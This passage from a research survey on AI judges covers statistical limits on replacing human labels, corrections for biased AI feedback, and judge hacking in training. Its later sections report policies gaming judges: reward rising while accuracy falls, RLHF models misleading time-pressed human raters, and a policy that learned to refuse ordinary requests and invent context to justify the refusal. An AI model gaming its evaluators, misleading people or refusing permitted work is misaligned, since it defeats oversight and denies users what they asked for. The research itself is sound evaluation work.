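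An agreement rate of 0.9 requires 0.9 × p + 0.1 × q = 0.9. If q is 1, p is 0.89, the judge approves 80 percent of all answers, and ρ² is 0.09 × 0.89² / 0.16, or about 0.44. If q is 0.5, p is 0.94, the judge approves 90 percent, and ρ² falls to 0.20. With the strict judge (q = 1), 100 gold labels are worth 180. With the judge that approves everything (q = 0), they are worth only 100, because its score never varies and so contains no information.

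The unbiased judge is less useful than the strict one, because a developer with some gold labels can subtract a bias but cannot recover information missing from the judge's scores. The limit exists because a good policy makes few mistakes. Here the policy wrote 100 bad answers and each judge made 100 mistakes, so those mistakes obscure the bad answers the judge is supposed to count.

The limit is much lower for judges that share the policy's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor is at most 1.125 when the policy is right whenever the judge is right and the two give the same answer whenever both are wrong. In the yes/no example above, it is about 1.01 for both policies. Gold labels would correct the ranking there, but the judge would contribute almost nothing.

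### Measurements on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues also measured how close real judges came to the theorem's upper limit. On MMLU, where the answer key supplied the gold labels, the factor stayed below two, and was often much lower, except when strong models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the chatbot comparisons described earlier, GPT-4 was the judge and the majority vote of human experts supplied the gold labels. The factor came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

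They also had the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give the probability that an answer was correct instead of a simple verdict, which helped consistently. The factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, but slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5 percent less accurate. They then looked at each MMLU subject separately, because a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in all 57 subjects. When those two models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other.

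These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the policy. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit on how many human labels prediction-powered inference can save rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available has no judge that much better.

### Where the limit applies

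The theorem is about measuring a policy's average score, not about how useful AI labels are as training data. It therefore does not conflict with the finding of Lee and colleagues that policies trained on AI labels did as well as those trained on human ones. But they relied on human raters to establish that, and the theorem does cover this kind of measurement.

The theorem also often doesn't apply to preference comparisons. There the true score is a win rate, and a new policy that beats its predecessor 55 percent of the time has a true score of 0.55. Most useful judges agree with people more often than that, so the theorem sets no limit on the savings, but the savings can be small anyway. The formula for the factor still applies, and at a win rate of 50 percent it gives 1.96 for a judge with 85 percent agreement and evenly divided mistakes. With 70 percent agreement, about what GPT-4 achieved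 on MT-Bench when the chatbots were of similar quality, the factor is only 1.19.

The limit can fail when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. The judge may then agree with the gold labels more often than the policy succeeds at its task, even if the judge is the weaker model overall. The next section covers how often this happens. Dorner and colleagues add that a developer with plenty of data to train a specialized evaluator could also exceed the limit.

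Another way around it is to accept that the estimate may be slightly biased in return for less noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the policy's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest. These gains are useful, but the method still needs human labels.

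Human labels also remain the bottleneck when the developer needs only a yes or no. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 10 percent, and the judge flags 80 percent of bad answers and 5 percent of good ones. A model exactly at the tolerance would have 12.5 percent of its answers flagged, so a model must have a flag rate clearly below that to pass. The paper estimates the judge's two error rates from a small human-labeled sample and lowers the maximum flag rate for passing to allow for the uncertainty. If the judge is good enough, this test recognizes safe models more often than one based on the human labels alone. But with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, every practical method the paper compared fell short of an ideal test using the exact error rates, and more labels from the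 judge would not have closed that gap.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the proof also applies when the judges are crowdworkers, as long as the gold labels come from someone more reliable. If the crowdworkers' majority answer is right less often than the policy, their labels can at most double the value of the experts' labels. All these methods assume that the gold labels are correct. If the experts share a misconception, the correction moves the estimate toward that misconception.

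### Training on corrected AI labels

Two groups extended this kind of correction to training in 2026. Both start from direct preference optimization, which works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the policy favors the losing answers. The simplest way to combine a few human labels with many AI labels is to put them all in one training set, but then the AI labels' bias stays in the loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, and Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, a study of image generators, estimate that bias and subtract it. On the pairs that people labeled, they compute the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human ones:

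corrected loss = loss on AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the human-labeled pairs)

Pham and colleagues show how this affects a single pair. The label is 1 if the right-hand image wins and 0 if the left-hand one does. If people have labeled a quarter of the pairs, each correction is multiplied by four to account for mistakes on the pairs nobody checked. When the judge's label is 0 and the human label is 1, the policy therefore trains toward a target of 4. When the two labels agree, the target remains the judge's label.

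The corrected loss is unbiased, so on average it equals the loss the developer would get if people had labeled every pair. This is because the two terms with AI labels cancel on average, leaving only the loss on human labels. This holds for any judge if the human-labeled pairs are a random sample of the whole set. A single training run can still give a poor result, because with few human labels the correction is noisy and the multiplication amplifies the noise.

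Xia and colleagues use stronger assumptions to get a stronger guarantee, a bound on how far the trained policy's reward can fall short of the best achievable. They assume that the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the kind of policy being trained can represent them. Under the bound, the number of human labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the rate at which the judge and people disagree, so reducing disagreement from 40 to 10 percent would cut that number to a quarter. But the bound has an unspecified constant, so developers cannot use it to calculate how many labels to buy.

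They propose a second method, which does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model and has the policy write new answers as it trains. They prove that with enough data the method estimates preferences more precisely than human labels alone, but only if the judge's error shrinks toward zero as the data grows. A frozen judge with a lasting bias does not meet this condition.

Pham and colleagues' result on how fast the policy improves requires the judge and the policy to learn from separate data. If a developer refits the judge on the same human labels that later correct it, the judge may reproduce those labels. The correction then falls to nearly zero, even though the judge may still be wrong on all the other pairs. A developer who refits the judge should therefore reserve some of the new labels only for the correction.

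Xia and colleagues' main experiments tested an easier problem than their title suggests. They made most of their "AI labels" by flipping 40 percent of the true labels at random, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. Random flips don't favor any kind of answer, unlike a judge that prefers long ones, for example. On a dialogue task, the policy trained on the uncorrected mixture beat the reference answers 55 percent of the time. The policy trained with the corrected method beat them 67 percent of the time, and the one trained on all the true labels did so 68 percent of the time.

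They also ran a more realistic version, with a small model as the judge and a larger one standing in for people. The two models agreed on 62 percent of pairs. The win rates were 72 percent for the mixture, 79 for the corrected method and 84 for the larger model's labels alone. The correction closed about 60 percent of the gap, compared with about 90 percent in the version with random flips. Models also graded the final answers, and in the realistic version the grader was the same model that stood in for people. Xia and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained on the small human-labeled set alone, so it is hard to tell how much the AI labels added.

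Pham and colleagues do include that comparison. They had human labels for 1,250 image pairs and labeled another 3,750 with a vision-language model that agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. With the image generator SDXL, the 1,250 human labels alone scored 22.57 on an automatic measure of human preference. Adding the AI labels raised the score to 22.61 without correction and to 22.83 with correction, close to the 22.84 from human labels on all 5,000 pairs.

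CLIP, an older model, matched human preferences only about half the time, so its labels were little better than guesses. With SDXL, correcting those labels gave a score of 22.57, the same as human labels alone, as the theory predicts. The result with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a smaller generator, is harder to explain, because the corrected CLIP labels raised the score from 21.76 to 21.90, nearly as much as the better judge's labels did. Some of that gain probably didn't come from information about human preferences in CLIP's labels.

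In both groups' main experiments, the policy trained on a fixed set of answer pairs, and the correction applies to those pairs. After training, the policy writes different answers. Xia and colleagues account for this change by reweighting the human labels. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write an answer as the earlier policy whose answers people labeled, that answer's label counts ten times as much. This works only if the earlier policy had a reasonable chance of writing every answer the current policy writes. If the current policy solves problems in a way the earlier one never did, there are no human labels to reweight, and the developer has to collect new ones.

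## Judging answers the judge could not have produced

When a policy solves a problem in a way that no earlier policy did, its judge may not have been able to solve that problem itself. The judge may still be able to grade the solution, because answering and judging are different abilities. Competence to answer is how often a model or a person gives a good answer to a question, and competence to judge is how reliably they can tell good answers to that question from bad ones. Competence to judge depends partly on who wrote the answers. For example, a judge may catch a weak model's arithmetic slip but miss a strong model's false assumption.

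People who expect AI feedback to keep working as policies improve often assume that judging is easier than answering, which is clearly true for some tasks but mostly false for others.

### A factorization and a strategy memo

Working by hand, a person can find the prime factors of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on until reaching the 23rd prime, 83. Verifying the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication and a quick check that both numbers are prime. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, a computer can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second but may have no practical way to find them. The check works equally well whoever found the factors, so a more capable policy doesn't make it less reliable.

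Suppose a policy writes a long memo advising a company to close its German plant in March, but doesn't mention that the company must first consult the works council, which represents the employees. Every sentence in the memo may be true, so checking each one would not reveal the omission. The judge has to think of the missing step itself, and a judge that can do this reliably could have written much of the memo.

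*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks much like this memo. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions based on European business cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten points a good answer should cover. Two experts graded every answer against the checklist and on five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication. One AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then graded the answers using the same checklists and qualities.

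The judge would have passed the agreement standard. Ignoring ties, the reported rank correlations imply that two experts ordered a pair of answers the same way 67 to 72 percent of the time, while the judge and an expert did so 74 to 76 percent of the time. But on the general qualities, the judge overrated the strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5, giving it 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave it 4.14. It underrated the weakest, Mistral Large, giving it 2.72 where the experts gave it 3.04.

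With the checklist, the judge no longer overrated Fable 5. It found that the model covered 61.0 percent of the points, compared with the experts' 61.9 percent. It scored the other five models 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the experts did. A plausible reason is that the experts had already identified the considerations in the checklist, so the judge only had to check whether each one was there. The pattern comes from a single judge in a study by a company, Sovrano AI, so it needs replication.

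### Judges on questions they could not answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's ability to judge answers to a question depends on its ability to answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question and its answer. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts labeled each of the 1,200 responses correct or incorrect three times. Five of the same models then served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not.

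The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it answered incorrectly, no reference | Questions it answered incorrectly, with a human-written reference |
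|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had failed, and Phi 4 did slightly worse than chance. Each judge failed a different set of questions, so the results can be compared within each row but don't fairly rank the judges. A correct reference restored most of the agreement on the failed questions, so difficulty can't fully explain the drop, though these questions are probably harder and their answers could be harder for anyone to judge.

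A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. On the finance questions, experts marked 68 percent of GPT-4o's own answers correct and 46 percent of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Yet Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen, given human-written references, could judge the same responses better than GPT-4o could without them.

Asking GPT-4o to write its own reference answer before judging helped only on questions it could answer. Its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on those questions, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the ones it could not answer, where it was comparing answers with its own wrong one. Judges were also more likely to approve a wrong answer when they had written it themselves, which matters for a developer whose judge is a copy of the policy.

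The references helped because they were correct, and it mattered much less that people had written them. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. So experts can save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing their own, but they still have to check it. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and the researchers found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in those for 15 of the 40 questions.

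A reference answer can also stay useful for longer than a preference label. A label covers only one pair of answers, while the judge can use a reference to grade any new answer the policy writes to the same question. This doesn't work when a question has several good answers and the policy writes one that the reference doesn't cover.

A judge's weakness on questions it cannot answer is easy to overlook during training. Suppose a judge and a policy can both answer the same 68 of 100 questions, and training raises the policy to 80. All 12 new correct answers are on questions the judge cannot answer, where its labels are least reliable. But an audit that samples all 100 questions evenly will mostly check the judge on questions it can answer, so the judge's average accuracy may look fine.

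### The same pattern in 2026 models

*No Free Labels* used models from 2024. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, ran a larger test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 15,336 questions about science, medicine and reasoning. In the main test, the same model wrote the answers and judged them. The researchers measured how well it could answer each question by the share of correct answers in at least 16 attempts. They measured how well it could judge by showing it several of its own answers and recording how often it ranked a correct one above a wrong one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance.

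Judging was easier than answering over most of the range. On the researchers' fitted curve, the judge was already halfway from chance to its best performance on questions it answered correctly only about 15 percent of the time. But on questions it almost never got right, it ranked the wrong answer higher more often than not. This changed little when every set it saw contained two correct and six wrong answers, so the rarity of correct answers doesn't fully explain the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the halfway point rose to 29 percent for multiple-choice questions and 37 percent for open ones.

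In another of their experiments, on 713 sets where most answers were wrong, the judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 68 percent of the time when it saw each answer with its reasoning, and 65 percent when it saw only the final answers. The judge may therefore have relied more on comparing the options with its own answer than on checking the reasoning. That would explain why it fails on questions it can't answer.

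This pattern did not always hold. When DeepSeek judged answers that another model, Mimo v2.5, gave with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek's accuracy hardly depended on how often Mimo was right. With Mimo's reasoning switched on, the steep rise returned, although DeepSeek's average accuracy was 85 percent in both cases. The difference may be because Mimo's success rate without reasoning is only weakly related to which questions DeepSeek can answer. Whatever the cause, the difference is evidence that a judge needs a new check when the policy changes.

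Smaller studies also find that judges' accuracy depends on what they know or what they are given. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges looked for errors with and without the source text. Their F1 scores, which penalize missed errors and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were about 0.2 without the source and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 percent, and an AI grader's marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

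### Errors that the judge and the policy share

A judge that cannot answer a question might also make the same mistakes as the policy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

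Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. A developer with a very strong policy probably needs a strong judge to follow its answers, but strong judges are also the most likely to share the policy's mistakes.

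Kim and colleagues also had the most accurate model from each company grade the other models, treating its own answers as correct, as in Dorner and colleagues' test on MMLU. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

Adding more AI judges may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of three language models. This did not beat the best individual judge on any dataset, and on one it did 12.8 points worse. The comparison somewhat favors the individual judge, because the researchers identified the best one on the same data. They also looked at 84 items that a different kind of judge, a decision model, had confidently got wrong. The language models' median verdict was the same wrong answer on 73 of them. Some of these items may have faulty human labels, since judges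 rarely agree on an answer without some reason. Only a careful person could tell the faulty labels from the judges' shared mistakes.

### Weak labelers that taught stronger models

A judge doesn't need to be as capable as the policy if its labels still push the policy in the right direction. Researchers have successfully trained models on labels from much weaker models.

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, as a labeler. They trained it on part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' preferences, and had it label the rest. They then trained larger models on either its labels or the original human labels for the same pairs, and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model. The models trained on OPT-125M's labels scored slightly higher at every size. For example, a model with 13 billion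 parameters, about 100 times as large as the labeler, scored 6.91 with OPT-125M's labels and 6.69 with human labels.

A bigger labeler made little difference. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the score was 4.84 with the weak labeler, 4.91 with Llama 3 8B and 4.52 with GPT-4, which was prompted rather than trained on this dataset. Tao and Li report that when the weak labeler disagreed with the crowdworker, its choice was better nearly half the time. This suggests that many of the crowdworkers' labels were mistaken or nearly random. A small model that learns the crowdworkers' general preferences and applies them consistently leaves out some of that noise.

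Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, improved on this method by giving more weight to the pairs about which the labeler is more confident. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by:

weight = 2 × (P(chosen answer preferred) − 0.5)

P is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the labeler's scores. A one-point lead gives a weight of 0.46 and a three-point lead gives 0.91, while a pair with equal scores has no effect. Afzali and colleagues trained labelers of at most half a billion parameters on human labels for 30 percent of the data, then had them label the other 70 percent. Policies trained on the labelers' output outscored policies trained on human labels for that same 70 percent, and the researchers report an advantage even when the labeler learned from only 20 percent of the data.

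These results strongly suggest that a developer can use human labels sparingly. The developer still needs some, because each labeler first learned from thousands of them. An ordinary reward model also learns from human labels, and it too is often smaller than the policy it trains.

They also provide little evidence about answers that the labeler can't assess. The main tests used everyday conversations and summaries, where the better answer is often the more helpful or less offensive one. A small model can learn to recognize such answers, and the larger policy can already write them, so the label only has to indicate which style to use. When one answer is a correct lease calculation and the other contains a subtle error, the label has to identify the correct one, and the judges in *No Free Labels* often couldn't do that.

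The scoring in both studies would also miss this problem. Both relied on reward models for their main results, and Tao and Li's additional check used GPT-4 on 100 prompts. If a labeler rewards a convincing mistake and the gold reward model also misses it, the policy's score goes up. Human raters could miss the mistake too, but experts with an answer key would not. Afzali and colleagues also report single training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

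Confidence weighting helps when the labeler is less confident about the pairs it gets wrong. But if the labeler is confidently wrong about difficult questions, the method gives those mistakes more weight than the labeler's correct but less confident labels.

### When people cannot judge either

People can also struggle to judge answers they could not have produced when they have no reference answer or assistant, so what a fresh label adds depends on both the person and the judge.

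| | AI judge can tell which answer is better | AI judge cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person can | Human labels mostly confirm the judge's | Human labels correct the judge |
| Unaided person cannot | Human labels add mistakes | Human labels record which answer looks better |

Unaided human labels improve the judge's competence only in the top right cell, as when an expert notices that the plant-closure memo omits the works council. In the top left cell, labels are still useful for audits, but refitting the judge to them teaches it little. The bottom left cell includes cases like a crowdworker hurriedly comparing two long programs that the judge can analyze correctly. The table covers only competence, not values.

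Expertise can move a question from the bottom row to the top. GPQA, which Ji and colleagues used, is a set of difficult four-option science questions. Rein and colleagues, who created it, reported that specialists in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though they had web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. These people were answering questions, but choosing among four given options is close to judging four short answers, so on such questions a label from a well-educated person in the wrong field is of little use.

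Even experts' "gold" labels are noisy. In *No Free Labels*, the experts who graded the finance answers had written the questions and could consult the reference answers and any outside source except chatbots. Still, across the whole dataset, all three labels were the same clear verdict on only 54 percent of the responses. The researchers left out another 14 percent because the experts reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. Much of the human competence behind these labels therefore came from time and reference material, which ordinary preference labelers rarely have.

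In *EuroExec*, an expert took about five hours to read and grade six answers to one question, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours. The experts often disagreed about individual answers, but their combined judgments were clear. On 33 questions they also graded answers written by other experts, without knowing which those were, and ranked the human answer first 74 percent of the time. So as of mid-2026, people could still recognize better work than the best models produced on these tasks. The study did not test whether they can recognize the better of two answers that both surpass an expert's.

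Training a model on human preferences can make labelers' judgment worse when they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people were more likely to accept its wrong answers. The model had learned to write answers that people approve of, including convincing wrong ones on tasks they couldn't check properly, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

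*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise warns that human annotations may no longer be reliable ground truth in some situations. A developer can check for this by mixing in answers of known quality, such as a correct proof and a copy with one invalid step. If neither the people nor the judge can tell them apart, the task belongs in the bottom right cell, and more labels of the same kind won't help. The labelers need more time, a verified reference or some other aid, such as a debate between models or a formal proof that a computer can check.

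## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in training, because its verdicts change what the policy writes next. Answers that the judge accepts become more likely whether or not they are correct, so training favors answers that exploit the judge's mistakes as well as better answers. Judge hacking occurs when training raises the judge's approval of the policy's answers without raising their true quality, and it can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone.

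### How selection makes a rare mistake common

In many current methods, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. Suppose 30 percent of a policy's answers are correct, 69 percent are obviously wrong, and 1 percent are wrong but convincing. A frozen judge accepts 90 percent of the correct answers, 10 percent of the obviously wrong ones and all of the convincing ones. On a test set of these answers, it agrees with the answer key 89 percent of the time.

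In a simple model of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in each round according to how often the judge accepts it:

new share = old share × acceptance rate for that kind / average acceptance rate

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Convincing wrong answers | Answers the judge accepts | Judge's agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 35% | 89% |
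| 3 | 95% | 4% | 90% | 86% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 91% | 82% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 94% | 50% |
| 50 | 13% | 87% | 99% | 12% |

Training helps at first because it removes the obviously wrong answers. After that, convincing wrong answers become more common relative to correct ones, because the judge accepts them slightly more often. The policy gets worse while its reward keeps rising. The judge treats each kind of answer as it did at the start, but the policy now mostly writes the kind that the judge gets wrong.

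The problem would have been hard to detect with the original test set. If the judge accepted only 80 percent of the convincing wrong answers, training would eliminate them, because correct answers would earn more reward. Yet the judge's agreement rate on the test set would be only 0.2 points higher.

A small test set can also mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 directories of code until it matched human labels 80 percent of the time. With the same instructions, agreement fell to 51.9 percent on the full suite of 54 repositories. The researchers also used an automatic optimizer to improve another model's prompt according to a judge's scores. The optimizer raised the scores by adding the judge's favored terms to every answer, without adding anything to the content.

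### Small policies against frozen judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured judge hacking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with an answer key. Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight frozen judges in twelve pairings. Before training, the policies solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer, and the reward was based on the probability the judge gave that the final answer was correct.

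The table shows half of the pairings, from the start of training to step 150.

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepts | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

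Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four points at any stage, which is about one standard error with 200 problems. Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes and no special trick. An AI agent classified 220 of them for the study and found a wrong plan in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54. The accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than the rejected ones.

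The lack of improvement could also mean that the training run was too short to teach these policies anything. Wang repeated the run with the answer key as the reward and tested the policies on 500 held-out problems. The 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges' rewards were the reason it had not improved before. The 0.5B policy improved by 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so it might have failed to improve under any reward.

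On the original 200 problems, the 0.5B policy ended at 32 percent when the answer key supplied the reward, but at 25 percent or lower with five of its seven judges.

Accuracy during training was misleading. With the 3B judge, for example, the share of the 0.5B policy's training answers that were correct rose from 24 to 39 percent. A policy samples its training answers with some randomness, while the held-out test used its most likely answer. Wang checked four of the pairings in which training accuracy rose and found that the policies were mostly just producing their most likely answer more consistently. That answer was not detectably more accurate than before.

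### The policy–judge gap or the judge's own quality

Researchers disagree about what determines how fast and how far judge hacking goes. Some attribute it to the gap in ability between the policy and the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) states that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", and reports that hacking started sooner when a frozen judge was weakened further. Others think the judge's own ability to separate right answers from wrong ones matters most. Weakening the judge can't show which explanation is correct, because it changes both the gap and the judge's quality.

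Whether the gap or the judge's quality is decisive affects re-anchoring. If it is the gap, a judge that was good enough for one policy can become unsafe for the next, even on familiar tasks. If it is the judge's quality, a good judge may last through several policies, but a poor one was unsafe from the start.

Wang tried to separate the accounts by comparing pairings in which they make different predictions. The study measures a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures the judge's lead over the policy as:

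lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The 3B judge's lead over the 0.5B policy was 2.40 (1.69 from the AUC of 0.844 plus 0.71 from the accuracy of 0.33), while the 7B judge's lead over the 1.5B policy was 1.49. According to the gap account, the 3B judge's acceptance of wrong answers should therefore have risen no faster than the 7B judge's. But it rose halfway from its starting rate to 100 percent in about 26 steps, while the 7B judge's took about 90. Another planned comparison also contradicted the gap account, because the judge with the larger lead reached the halfway point in about 19 steps and the one with the smaller lead took about 37.

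A higher judge AUC also predicted less hacking late in training. Across the twelve pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the judge's lead and the depth of hacking was −0.30 (95 percent interval −0.80 to 0.34).

These results favor the judge's quality over its lead as a predictor of hacking, but twelve pairings are too few to settle the question. The lead is the logit of the AUC minus a constant for each policy, so with only two policies, the two measures rank the pairings similarly. The difference between their correlations with hacking could be zero for both speed and depth. The same judges and policies appear in several pairings, so the results are less independent than the intervals assume. Each pairing had only two to four runs.

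The study also barely tests policies that are stronger than their judges, the case that most concerns supporters of the gap account. In eleven of the twelve pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the twelfth, a 0.6B judge from the newer Qwen3 family graded the 1.5B policy, but that judge solved 58.5 percent of the problems itself, nearly as many as the policy. A better test would need several more policies, including some clearly stronger than their judges.

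AUC is not the full explanation either. The small Qwen3 judge and a 3B Llama judge had almost the same AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers, yet the Qwen3 judge was easier to fool. AUC also depends on the policy. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. A stronger policy can therefore reduce the quality of an unchanged judge, which makes the two accounts harder to separate. One author and an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, did all the work, so an independent replication would help.

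### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended requests with no answer key. Their gold labels were scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, either directly or after reasoning, and then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

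All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended with high scores from their own judge and low scores from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed this result but didn't prevent it. When policies were trained against reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

The judges' accuracy before training did not predict which would work. The table gives their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

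| Judge | Agreement before training | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.89 | High |

Of these judges, training against the one with the highest agreement led to hacking, while training against the 4B judge, which had slightly lower agreement, produced a policy with high gold scores. Reasoning helped only when the judge had learned it from the gold judge's reasoning, and longer reasoning helped more.

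The researchers then inspected more than 100 examples from one of the successful policies, Llama 3.1 8B trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In these examples, the policy refused ordinary requests and added false context that made the refusal look correct. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the 8B policy scored 89.6 percent, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. It scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another 8B policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2 percent on them, almost the same as o3. That policy also relied on misleading additions to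 its answers.

The reasoning judges improved agreement with the gold judge when a policy was trained against them, which was the experiment's stated objective. This may be because they copied the gold judge closely enough to share its weaknesses, so a policy that exploited the small judge would also exploit the large one. That doesn't fully explain why the same pattern worked on GPT-4.1, though different models often share errors.

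Liu and colleagues collected no human preference labels, but a person would not need to know more than gpt-oss-120b to see that a refusal was not the essay the user had requested. Although newer judges may resist this pattern, the example is a strong argument for having people read some of the current policy's answers even when several AI judges approve of them.

### Why "surpasses" is a poor threshold

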